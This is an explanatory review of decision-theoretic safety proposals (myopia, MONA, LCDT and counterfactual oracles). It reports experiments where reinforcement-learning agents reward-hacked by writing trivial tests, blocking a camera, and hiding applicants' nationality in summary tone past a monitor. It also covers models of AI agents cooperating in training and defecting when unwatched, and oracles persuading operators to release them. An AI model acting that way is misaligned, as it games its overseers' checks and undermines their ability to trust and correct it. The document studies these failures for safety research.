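Even a myopic CDT agent can refrain from pressing the button if it is uncertain about its own position. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it still gains the agent 1 but takes 10 from every agent at a time step after 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the time may be one of those agents, and it refrains if it gives this a probability above 10%. At 20%, for example, pressing is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. An AI system that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployed is in a similar position, and it may behave deceptively because of what it would gain if it were deployed.

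The next example has two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. However, there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before assigning payoffs, so when one cooperates and the other defects, each can expect (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating then yields 1 rather than 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 rather than −1 against a defector. Alice does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, and she can work this out without a theory of correlated choices.

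The last of these games has two buttons. STOP ends the game and gives the agent a reward of 1. DEFERENCE takes 1 from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. STOP seems better for an agent that already exists, but the agent may be inside a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, pressing DEFERENCE improves its chance of existing. Xu and Hubinger think the problem can also arise without a simulation, because a predecessor might reason about which button its successor will press.

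Myopia also doesn't determine the agent's goal within the current episode, which could be to not press the button. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice, since they expect training to find simpler goals first.

They trace most of these failures to agents that are "too smart", and suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent following it would always defect against its copies and break any acausal deal it seemed to have made. It would never doubt which agent it is, and it would refuse to pay for the sake of a simulation. It would never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. CDT meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because a CDT agent can often gain by rewriting itself. LCDT is a stricter rule of the same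 general kind.

### MONA

Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic cognition, which they admit nobody has defined precisely, from myopic training. Myopic training is much easier to specify, but it may or may not produce myopic cognition. The most developed version is *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025).

MONA applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA credits it only with rI + rA, where rI is the immediate reward and rA is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to take useful first steps in a long plan, but only when the overseer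 can see why they are useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

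In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness, and the agent earns reward when its code passes them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a working sorting program. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents on self-written tests but higher on a held-out set of good tests.

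In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. Its reward is 1 if the decision matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the label every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The best possible average reward without using nationality is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

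The MONA agents scored roughly 0.4, the score possible without cheating. The ordinary agents scored higher, although a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

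Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates in the data that the team released for neural-network agents:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |
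|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from the team's own results, so they don't amount to an independent replication.

Two further experiments in the grid help explain the result. In a version where Farquhar and colleagues could set the planning horizon exactly, longer horizons led to more cheating. They also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

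### Where MONA's protection stops

MONA depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In one loan experiment, the team replaced the grader's approval with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The hacking returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Approval has to reflect what the overseer judges sensible in advance, because basing it on outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

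Approval that comes only from foresight can still reward long-term planning. In an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Filan (2025) raised an objection from Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book that will turn out to be propaganda for AI. The overseer imagines how the book will continue, likes what he imagines and approves. The system has earned its reward by planning far ahead, although training counted only one step. Lindner's general defence of the method is that the first steps of a hack usually look odd to a human, so they earn less approval than ordinary steps. This is plausible for a hack like blocking a camera, but a good opening paragraph doesn't look odd.

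The coding result is also partly due to the grader. A single trivial test can be correct, so a grader that judged only correctness would not have marked it down. Lindner told Filan that the grading model probably also favoured more thorough tests, and that the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

A real overseer will be less reliable than the ideal approval used in the grid. Heath replaced that approval with simple learned classifiers. His best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what he intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to do anything well, including hacking.

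None of these experiments tests the reasoning in the button game. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no "control incentive" over later states and rewards, meaning it could not raise its score by setting them directly. The proof uses a causal diagram, in which an agent has a control incentive over something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward it optimizes. MONA removes the later rewards at the end of those chains.

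A myopic EDT agent can refrain from pressing the button without such a chain. It ignores the effect of its choice on the next episode's reward. It refrains in the hope of avoiding a loss caused by the previous episode's choice, which it cannot affect. So an agent could satisfy the theorem and still refrain. Testing whether MONA produces such agents would require training them in a setting where the reward in one episode depends on what a similar agent did in another.

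The team's closest experiment was an auction game between two agents that could talk to each other. Each agent had the higher spending limit in half of the auctions. The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny, and expected agents trained with MONA to keep bidding against each other. Agents trained the ordinary way did experiment with collusion, sometimes by hiding their limits in their opening bids, but they went back to competing, and the result was inconclusive. Even stable collusion would have provided little evidence about copies that cannot communicate, because these agents could exchange messages.

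MONA changes only what training rewards. Lindner agreed with Filan that it addresses badly specified rewards, not unwanted goals a model already has. A model could start one-step training with such goals, or with a habit of reasoning about its copies, and the training would not necessarily remove either. Other kinds of training can also undo myopia.

A drawback of MONA is that it can keep agents from learning good strategies that their overseers don't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the harm those systems could do is still limited. Developers who want agents for long tasks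 also have commercial reasons to avoid it.

### Yudkowsky's conditions for a bounded agent

A myopic agent values only the present but may think about anything. In a 2018 discussion with the AI researcher Michael Cohen, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed limiting what an agent thinks about. Cohen was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would turn out well for humanity. Yudkowsky disagreed, but he thought designers could plausibly get away with CDT in a first, limited system. In his view, that system should think only about things near in space, time and probability, and should not be superintelligent across all domains or free to modify itself.

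An agent that thinks only about what is near it in space and time won't consider copies or superintelligences too far away to affect it, or bargain with other episodes or with agents that do not exist yet. The limit on time would settle the button game in a different way from myopia. The EDT agent refrains from taking the 1 because it considers what its predecessor did, while an agent that never thinks about other episodes takes it.

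Limiting the agent to reasonably probable possibilities prevents far-fetched scenarios with enormous stakes from influencing its decisions. Suppose a CDT agent assigns a one-in-a-million chance to being in a simulation whose owner will give it 100 million units of reward for obeying him. The offer has an expected value of 100, which could easily outweigh the reward from its ordinary work. An agent that ignores possibilities below one in a thousand would never consider the offer. The same cut-off would not help the agent that is unsure whether its time step is past 1,000, because a probability of 10% is well above the cut-off.

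The limit on general intelligence makes it less likely that the agent will reach the excluded subjects indirectly. For example, a system that is superhuman only at engineering may be unable to model another agent well enough to notice that their choices are linked or to predict the other's commitments. Yudkowsky was especially worried about such commitments. Suppose a CDT agent must propose a split of $10 with an LDT agent, and neither gets anything if the LDT agent refuses. If the CDT agent predicts that the LDT agent will refuse anything below $9.99, it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

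The ban on free self-modification keeps an agent from removing its other limits. A CDT agent might expect to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor who will examine its code tonight. If it rewrites itself now as an agent that takes one box, the predictor will put the million in the box. The agent therefore has an ordinary causal reason to stop being a CDT agent, and it could remove its other limits in the same way if they reduced its reward.

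Cohen replied that a sufficiently powerful first system would prevent any rival from arising, so it would never have to bargain with an LDT agent. Yudkowsky had a more modest job in mind for the first system. It would stop the next AI system, built perhaps three months later without the right goals, from destroying the world. Even that requires a lot of thinking about other developers, what they might build and how to stop them. The limits on what the system thinks about would have to allow this but exclude distant agents and unlikely simulators, and Yudkowsky did not say where to draw them.

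## Choice rules that count only causal influence

Making an agent follow CDT is a simple way to try to keep it out of acausal reasoning without limiting what it may think about or how far ahead it may plan. A CDT agent usually takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its twin. But CDT only tells the agent to choose by the effects of its act. The agent still has to work out what those effects are, and some reasonable beliefs about them lead it to take one box.

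### An agent that may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent in detail and watching which boxes the simulation takes. The simulated agent sees the same boxes and has the same thoughts as the real one, so neither can tell which it is. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out what a CDT agent does if it gives a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. Taking only the opaque box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 in expectation, because a simulated agent that does so causes the predictor to put in the million. Taking both boxes gains 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, because a real agent that does so gets the extra thousand. The CDT agent therefore takes one box for entirely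 causal reasons, and it would do the same at any probability above 1/1,001 of being the simulation.

The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about money outside the simulation. An agent that cared only about what it receives itself would take both boxes, since a simulated agent gains nothing from money paid to someone else. A myopic agent that cares only about reward in its own episode might be like this. But an agent whose goal is to cure a disease in the real world has that goal whether or not it is simulated, so the argument applies to it.

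The same uncertainty can make a CDT agent cooperate with its twin. Suppose two copies of an AI system play the twin prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, and both want Ann to be rich. Ann receives the winnings from Room 1, and a stranger receives those from Room 2. A copy in Room 1 earns Ann an extra $1,000 by defecting, while a copy in Room 2 earns her an extra $1,000,000 by cooperating. A copy that doesn't know which room it is in therefore cooperates, with the same expected advantage as in Newcomb's problem.

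If its door were numbered, the copy in Room 1 would defect. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about twins who wear differently coloured shoes, since each then knows which twin she is. Numbering the door wouldn't help much against a predictor, who can put the same number on the simulated door.

### Taylor's result

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) shows that this agreement between CDT and LDT holds quite generally. UDT, or updateless decision theory, follows the policy that had the best expected result at the outset. In Taylor's setting, an agent may face several decisions that look the same to it, some of them inside a predictor's simulation, and it remembers nothing from one to the next. A CDT agent considers what its act would cause at the decision it is facing. Since it can't tell which decision that is, it needs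 a probability for each.

Taylor weights each decision by the number of times the agent can expect to face it. This rule is called the *self-indication assumption*, or SIA. She proves that if a policy is best by UDT's standard, a CDT agent that uses these weights and expects to follow the policy never has a reason to depart from it. The proof is roughly as follows.

1. Take any policy and change it slightly, so that on seeing a certain observation the agent chooses act B a little more often and act A a little less often.
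2. The change affects the expected result at every decision where the agent sees that observation. The total effect is the gain from choosing B at each such decision, multiplied by how often the agent faces that decision, and added up.
3. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is what a CDT agent with SIA weights calculates when it compares B with A.
4. So if the CDT agent would prefer B, the small change improves the policy, and the original policy was not the best one.

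The probability an agent assigns to being simulated can affect its choice. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin and, on heads, fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it runs one simulation of the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent could therefore be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. The expected number of agents in each position is 1/2, so SIA gives each position a probability of 1/3. A rival rule gives heads and tails 1/2 each and splits the 1/2 for tails equally between the two agents, so the probability of being simulated is 1/4.

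With a million dollars at stake, the agent takes one box under either rule. If the opaque box instead contains either $2,500 or nothing, a policy of taking one box earns 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 on average, and a policy of taking both earns 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625.

| Probability of being simulated | Expected gain from taking one box | Expected gain from taking both | CDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
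| 1/3 (SIA) | $833 | $667 | One box |
| 1/4 (rival rule) | $625 | $750 | Both boxes |

The converse of Taylor's result is false, because a CDT agent can stick to a bad policy. Suppose an agent faces the same choice twice without remembering the first time. It gets 10 if it chooses A both times, 1 if it chooses B both times, and nothing if it mixes them. If a CDT agent expects to choose B on the other occasion, it does best to choose B now, so it can keep choosing B and get 1, while UDT chooses A and gets 10.

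The theorem also assumes that the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the method works when a predictor or twin depends on the agent in some other way. In one of their examples, a twin's chance of cooperating rises along a curve from 1/6 if the agent never cooperates to 5/6 if it always does. The agent can treat the twin as someone who runs three simulations of it and copies the majority's action with probability 5/6. More generally, they construct suitable beliefs whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump, they prove that in some cases no reasonable beliefs about its position lead a CDT agent to the best policy.

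Whether the agent should hold such beliefs is a separate question. A predictor who works from the agent's genes need not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the forecast, since anything certain to match its choice plays the same role as a copy. A designer who wants the agent to take both boxes could try to build it without that view. But when predictors do run simulations, the agent would have to ignore good evidence that it might be in one.

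### Learning that the choice matters

A CDT agent can also end up taking one box without considering simulations. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski points out that an agent may have to learn what causes what by experiment. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and a perfect predictor foresees every toss. It finds a million dollars whenever it takes one box and a thousand whenever it takes both. By the usual standards of a randomised trial, the number of boxes it takes affects what is inside. No experiment the agent could run would show otherwise, so it learns to take one box.

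If the predictor can't foresee the coin, the agent learns to take both boxes, just as an EDT agent learned from random exploration to ignore its correlation with a predictor. More generally, Demski says the agent learns to take one box if the predictor knows the agent's act better than the agent does. He adds that the claim about CDT rests on assumptions about how such an agent learns, which others may dispute. A designer could reject them by giving the agent a fixed rule that causes always come before their effects. The agent would then take both boxes regardless of the results of its experiments.

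Demski's condition implies that a ban on self-prediction can conflict with a rule that counts only causal influence. Suppose an agent leans towards taking one box on some days and both on others, and the predictor can detect this leaning with moderate accuracy. If the agent can also detect its leaning, it will notice that, among days when it leans the same way, its final choice makes no difference to what is in the box. An agent built not to predict itself can't make this comparison. If it learns from its record rather than from random trials, it may mistake the correlation between its choice and the box's contents for an effect of its choice, as Holtman's planner might with a copy working nearby.

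### LCDT

CDT can keep an agent from cooperating with its copies, but it doesn't stop the agent from deceiving people, because deception works through ordinary causes. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a stricter rule, *lonely causal decision theory* (LCDT), under which the agent assumes that its act cannot influence any other decision, including its own later ones.

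1. It starts with a causal graph of its situation. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. One node is the agent's present decision, and another is the result it cares about.
2. The graph marks every node that represents a decision by an agent. These include decisions by people, by other AI systems and by the agent itself in the future.
3. The agent follows every path from its present decision to another marked decision and removes the last arrow on it, which is the one that enters the other decision.
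4. Each decision that has lost an arrow still needs a probability for each of its outcomes. The agent gets these by averaging over a fixed prior for its own present act.
5. It sets its present decision to each option in turn, calculates the expected result on the cut graph, and takes the best option.

For example, suppose an agent wants a door open and can ask a man to open it. He will open it with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the agent's prior probability of asking is 0.5, the average probability that he opens the door is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On the cut graph, the man opens the door with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to ask.

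Removing only the last arrow still lets the agent see its effects on everything except decisions. If it writes a report for a manager, it expects its typing to change the text, but it expects the manager to act the same way whatever the text contains.

The agent needs the full graph to make predictions, so it makes the cuts only when choosing an action. This is similar to planning in an edited copy of the world, and Holtman describes it in a comment on the LCDT post as a version of his own method.

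### LCDT and the predictor

Shimi and Hubinger do not test LCDT on Newcomb's problem, but its behaviour there follows from the definition. In the usual version, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, so no causal path leads from the agent's choice to the predictor's decision, and LCDT has no link to cut. It therefore takes both boxes, as CDT does. For the same reason, it defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

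LCDT differs from CDT when the agent thinks it may be the simulation. In that case, the causal graph has a path from the agent's choice to the predictor's decision about the box, and from there to the money. If the graph marks the predictor as an agent, LCDT removes the arrow from the agent's choice to the predictor's decision. The agent then expects the box to be full with the same probability whatever it does, so taking one box gains nothing even in the simulation. The agent takes both boxes because doing so still gains $1,000 if it is real. LCDT gives the same answer if the agent has learned from experiment that its choice affects the predictor's decision.

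This works only if the graph marks the predictor as an agent. A simple machine could run the simulation and fill the box whenever the simulated agent takes one box. If the graph marks the machine as an ordinary object, the path to the money contains no other agent, so LCDT leaves that path intact.

| How the boxes are filled | CDT agent | LCDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| By a predictor who has finished, with no simulation | Takes both | Takes both |
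| By a predictor marked as an agent, who may be simulating the chooser | Takes one | Takes both |
| By an unmarked machine, which may be simulating the chooser | Takes one | Takes one |

A commenter on the LCDT post raises a more worrying version. A hostile agent could run 1,000 simulated copies of an LCDT agent and reward each copy for an act it wants the real agent to perform. An LCDT agent that considered itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001 would be almost sure it was simulated. If a simple program checks the act and pays the reward, LCDT has no arrow to cut, so the real agent may well perform the act. The commenter suggests giving the agent better prior beliefs or a different decision theory.

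### LCDT and the overseer

Shimi and Hubinger designed LCDT mainly to prevent deception during training. In one of their test problems, an agent passes through training steps, where an overseer watches it, and deployment steps, where nobody watches. The agent can't tell the two apart and remembers nothing. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating in training earns nothing and lets the agent continue. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and an agent that cooperates all the way to the end gets nothing.

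With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average. This average is highest, about 1.56, when p is 5/8, while an agent that always defects earns 1. A CDT agent with Taylor's weights also settles on p = 5/8. It therefore gets through training by cooperating 3/8 of the time, and may then defect when nobody is watching.

An LCDT agent reasons about each step separately. If it is in training, its action affects the result only through the overseer's decision. LCDT has removed the arrow from the action to that decision, so the agent expects the same result whether it cooperates or defects. If it is in deployment, defecting earns 4. Defecting is therefore better overall, however small the chance of being in deployment. So the agent always defects, even in training, where the overseer sees it defect and it earns only 1.

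The designers want this result because it exposes the agent's bad incentives early. In the comments, Hubinger describes the aim as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers can then correct the behaviour they see without worrying that the agent is pretending, although LCDT does not itself improve the agent's goals.

Another test concerns deception over many rounds, in which the agent earns points by matching a person's choices. Suppose each of nine early rounds is worth 1 point, the last is worth 100, and the agent knows what the person will do in the early rounds. If the agent gets all nine wrong, the person will copy it in the last round. Otherwise the person will choose at random. Failing on purpose earns 100 points, while trying to match every time earns 9 + 50 = 59 on average. A CDT agent fails on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that its early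 answers can't affect the person's last decision or its own, so it tries to match in every round.

Shimi and Hubinger also tried weaker and stronger cuts. If the agent may influence one further decision on each path before the cut, it again fails on purpose in the early rounds, and in most of their tests it also modifies itself when it can. If the rule also removes the arrows between other agents, the agent can no longer predict how people respond to one another.

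### What an LCDT agent can do

An agent that sees no point in asking someone to open a door will be useless for many jobs. It can't learn to please a human judge, because it expects the same verdict whatever it does. Holtman notes that if its reward comes from a person, every plan looks equally good to it. If the reward comes from a sensor that the graph treats as an ordinary object, the agent can work normally and has less reason to manipulate people nearby.

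Shimi and Hubinger therefore want to use LCDT for imitation. In their simplest test, a person chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent earns a point for choosing the same one. The agent's choice affects its score but not the person, so LCDT cuts no causal links. The agent picks the more likely action and matches the person 75% of the time.

The proposal for harder questions is to have the agent imitate HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent would predict HCH's answer and give it as its own. If a CDT agent could also alter its internal model of HCH, it might make the model always give the same answer, which is easy to match. An LCDT agent would have no reason to do this, because it assumes that it can't influence agents, including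 the people in the model.

LCDT still allows some long-term plans. An agent that wants paperclips can start building a factory if no one else's decision comes between the building and the paperclips. It assumes it can't influence its later self, but it may expect, based on its prior, that its later self will probably continue the work. One commenter suggests a prior on which the agent expects to do nothing after its current action. This would remove its reason to start the factory, but also its reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages, which most difficult tasks require.

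### Who counts as an agent

LCDT needs a graph in which the agents are marked correctly. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that its guarantees fail otherwise. For example, a system might model a person as a large collection of cells, none of which is an agent. LCDT would then cut no links, and the system could plan to deceive the person by acting on the cells. They hope that a system trained on human writing will acquire the concept of an agent, which people use constantly. They also suggest teaching the system to mark agents as people do, because people tend to see agency where there is none.

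Marking too many things as agents is the safer mistake, but it makes the system less useful. A system that treats a thermostat as an agent, for example, has no reason to change its setting. Training that rewards performance may favour graphs that mark fewer things as agents, because each thing left unmarked gives the system another way to get results.

Even with a correctly marked graph, LCDT protects only people's decisions, so the agent can still interfere with what those decisions lead to. Joe Collman, a commenter on the post, imagines a person choosing between buttons A and B. The agent predicts that she will press A and secretly rewires the buttons so that A does what B used to do. LCDT allows this because the agent has not influenced her choice. Shimi replies that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, because it assumes that discovery wouldn't change what anyone does,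 so developers should see it in training. Collman accepts that this will often work, but he worries that if developers keep removing the tricks they notice, only undetected ones will remain.

### Learning and imitation outside the rule

LCDT specifies how an agent chooses once it has a graph, but something else has to build the graph. A commenter doubts that choosing and graph-building can be kept separate, since a system able to learn causal relations would also realise that the arrows LCDT removes belong in the graph. Hubinger answers that the agent should know about those arrows but not use them when it chooses. The agent would also have no reason to replace LCDT with another rule, because it assumes it can't influence its own later decisions.

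This answers the worry that the agent will abandon LCDT, but it leaves the learning process unrestricted. Most of the work in imitating HCH is building a good model of it. If the part of the system that does this work plans ahead or has its own goals, LCDT does not restrain it. Shimi and Hubinger's tests use small, hand-drawn graphs, so they don't address this problem.

Imitation raises a related problem. HCH thinks about the long-term effects of its answers, so an agent that imitates it well must think about them too. Shimi replies that the agent does this only to work out what HCH would answer, not to bring those effects about, and that it has no reason to make HCH easier to predict later. Its answers will be deceptive only if HCH's would be, though Shimi is less confident than Hubinger that HCH would be honest. The agent's safety therefore depends on choosing someone safe to imitate.

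Collman adds that an accurate simulation of HCH would contain simulated people, whom LCDT would mark as agents. An LCDT agent trying to improve its simulation would assume that its changes had no effect through those people, so it would misjudge which changes helped. Hubinger calls this a real concern. He hopes the agent can work out HCH's answers without creating any agents inside itself, which he thinks would also be safer, but he accepts that there may be no efficient way to do this.

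### False beliefs about people

Collman's clearest objection concerns an agent that considers burning a man's kite. The agent gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the man's options, which are to move the kite left, move it right, or wave his arms in anger. If the agent burns the kite, the man can't move it. But LCDT has removed the arrow from the burning to his decision, so on the cut graph he still flies the kite with probability 2/3. Collman concludes that the agent's model of the world is incoherent. Holtman replies that a causal model will still produce a strange answer, in which the man goes through the motions of flying a kite that is no longer there.

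Hubinger accepts the incoherence. He points out that it arises only when the agent chooses, so it doesn't corrupt what the agent learns. He asks what harm it would do. Collman suggests the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its later self will give the same answers anyway. More generally, an LCDT agent ignores any harm to its goal that comes through someone's reaction. If a plan saves a factory $1 in electricity but makes the only engineer resign, at a cost of $100,000, the agent counts the $1 and ignores the resignation.

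Hubinger's answer is the same as for defection. An LCDT agent that would delete itself in deployment will also do so in training, where developers can see and correct it. An agent that aims only to imitate HCH would have less occasion for such mistakes, because HCH wouldn't delete itself. This defence is reasonable if developers can see and undo the system's mistakes during training. It is much weaker for an agent that acts freely in the world, where a harmful opportunity may first come up after deployment. Developers would then have had no earlier mistake to correct, even though the agent had hidden nothing.

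## Oracles and predictors that gain nothing from the effects of their answers

LCDT gives an agent false beliefs about how people react, which keeps it from manipulating them. Designers of an oracle can instead leave its beliefs accurate and arrange its rewards so that people's reactions never raise its score. The oracle may then be able to predict how depositors would respond to each forecast of a bank run, but it has no incentive to prefer one response to another.

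### An oracle paid only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead its operators to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. If people read the oracle's answers and reward it in the ordinary way, it will give an answer that gets it released.

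In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which they call an *erasure*. A single question goes as follows.

1. An operator asks for some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. The device decides at random whether to erase the answer. The chance of an erasure might be 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.
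4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until it can measure F, then pays the oracle according to its accuracy.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as the negative squared error, −(F − o)². The expected reward is the chance of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The oracle cannot change the chance of an erasure, and its answer cannot affect F after one, so it does best by reporting the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer. A message that tricks people into releasing the oracle gets no reward, because people only read answers in episodes where the reward is 0.

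The oracle must not be able to influence the random device. Under squared error, its reward is exactly 0 when people read the answer and at most 0, usually less, when the answer is erased, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changes the result, because the company then makes 70% of what it would have made anyway plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error on those fell to zero. It still made errors on the answers people read, because it kept forecasting 6 for a company that then made 7.8. The only published forecast that would be accurate for this company is 10.5.

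### Four oracles with the same problem

Armstrong later compared four designs on a simpler problem. At each step, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5. A number y whose average depends on x then appears, and the oracle's loss is (x − y)².

Two announcements are fixed points. If the oracle announces −2, y averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the expected loss is 1. If it announces 4, y averages 4 with a standard deviation of 4, so the expected loss is 16. If it announces −2.5, which is not quite a fixed point, y is always −3 and the loss is only 0.25. Armstrong also made the loss zero at 2.5, to represent a rare message that hacks the set-up or tricks the people in it.

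The *deluded oracle* treats its announcements as having no effect and announces the average of all y values so far. The low-bandwidth oracle takes the effect of its announcements into account, but it may announce only whole numbers. It tries each of the 11 allowed numbers, then keeps announcing the one with the lowest average loss. The high-bandwidth oracle does the same with 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1. For the counterfactual oracle, one announcement in ten is erased and replaced by 0, and the oracle learns only from those steps.

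| Design | Where it settles | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, and 9 at −5 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 in about half of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5, the cheating message | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 after an erasure, 2 when people read it |

The deluded oracle never chooses an announcement for its effects, yet it usually ends up at 4, the worse fixed point, because announcements near 4 move toward it as the oracle learns, while those near −2 move away. For example, an announcement of −1.9 is followed by an average y of −1.8, which pulls the next announcement further from −2. So an oracle can push the world into a bad state even without an incentive to manipulate, and designers have to deal with this problem separately.

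The high-bandwidth oracle has the opposite fault, because it models its influence well and can search widely enough to find the cheat. The counterfactual oracle doesn't cheat, because answering 2.5 has no effect when 0 is announced instead. It settles on 1, the average of y when the announcement is 0, but y averages 2 when people read that answer.

### What the erasures leave unsolved

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This makes little difference to a question about next week's weather. But suppose a government asks how many people an epidemic will kill, and would order a lockdown on hearing a high number. The oracle would predict how many would die if the government never saw its answer, which is useful as a warning but a poor forecast. Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's answer with an ordinary forecast for the same question. A large gap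 between the two would show that publishing the prediction has a large effect.

The questions must also have answers that an automatic system can score. For example, an oracle can say whether a medical treatment works only if someone still tests the treatment when the answer is erased before anyone sees it. Critics of the design pointed out that a very capable oracle might try to corrupt the scoring system in exactly the episodes where people have promised not to look. In their view, the design rules out manipulation only by assuming a machine that nobody can manipulate.

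Erasures also slow down learning. If the device erases 1% of answers, the oracle learns only from those, and people read the other 99% while it is still guessing. One critic worried that it might produce a harmful message by chance. Another replied that nothing in training pushes it towards such messages, and that a random answer has almost no chance of being one. This seems right, and developers could also train the oracle on past data before anyone reads its answers, then use the erasures to help keep it up to date. Because the device chooses which answers to erase after the oracle has answered, the oracle can't behave differently on the answers that count for training.

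The argument that the oracle won't manipulate people also requires it to be myopic. If it cared about later episodes, it could use an answer that people read today to get them to ask easier questions tomorrow, and so score higher at the next erasure. Even an oracle that cares only about its own episode might do this if it reasons like the EDT agent in the button game, because helping its successors would be evidence that its predecessors had helped it. The erasures remove the causal reason to manipulate people, so the oracle must also act only for causal reasons.

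Using several oracles can bring back self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose two oracles have separate erasures, and whenever the device erases one oracle's answer, people read the other's. Each oracle is rewarded for forecasting a world in which people read the other's forecast. For the company that would have made 6, each should announce 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × the other's forecast. The two forecasts agree at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the erasures were meant to exclude. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. To avoid the problem, both oracles would have to forecast what happens if nobody reads either answer.

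### Limiting what an oracle can say

The low-bandwidth oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper may choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. People always read the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next, so it still has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers, but it can only choose them from the list.

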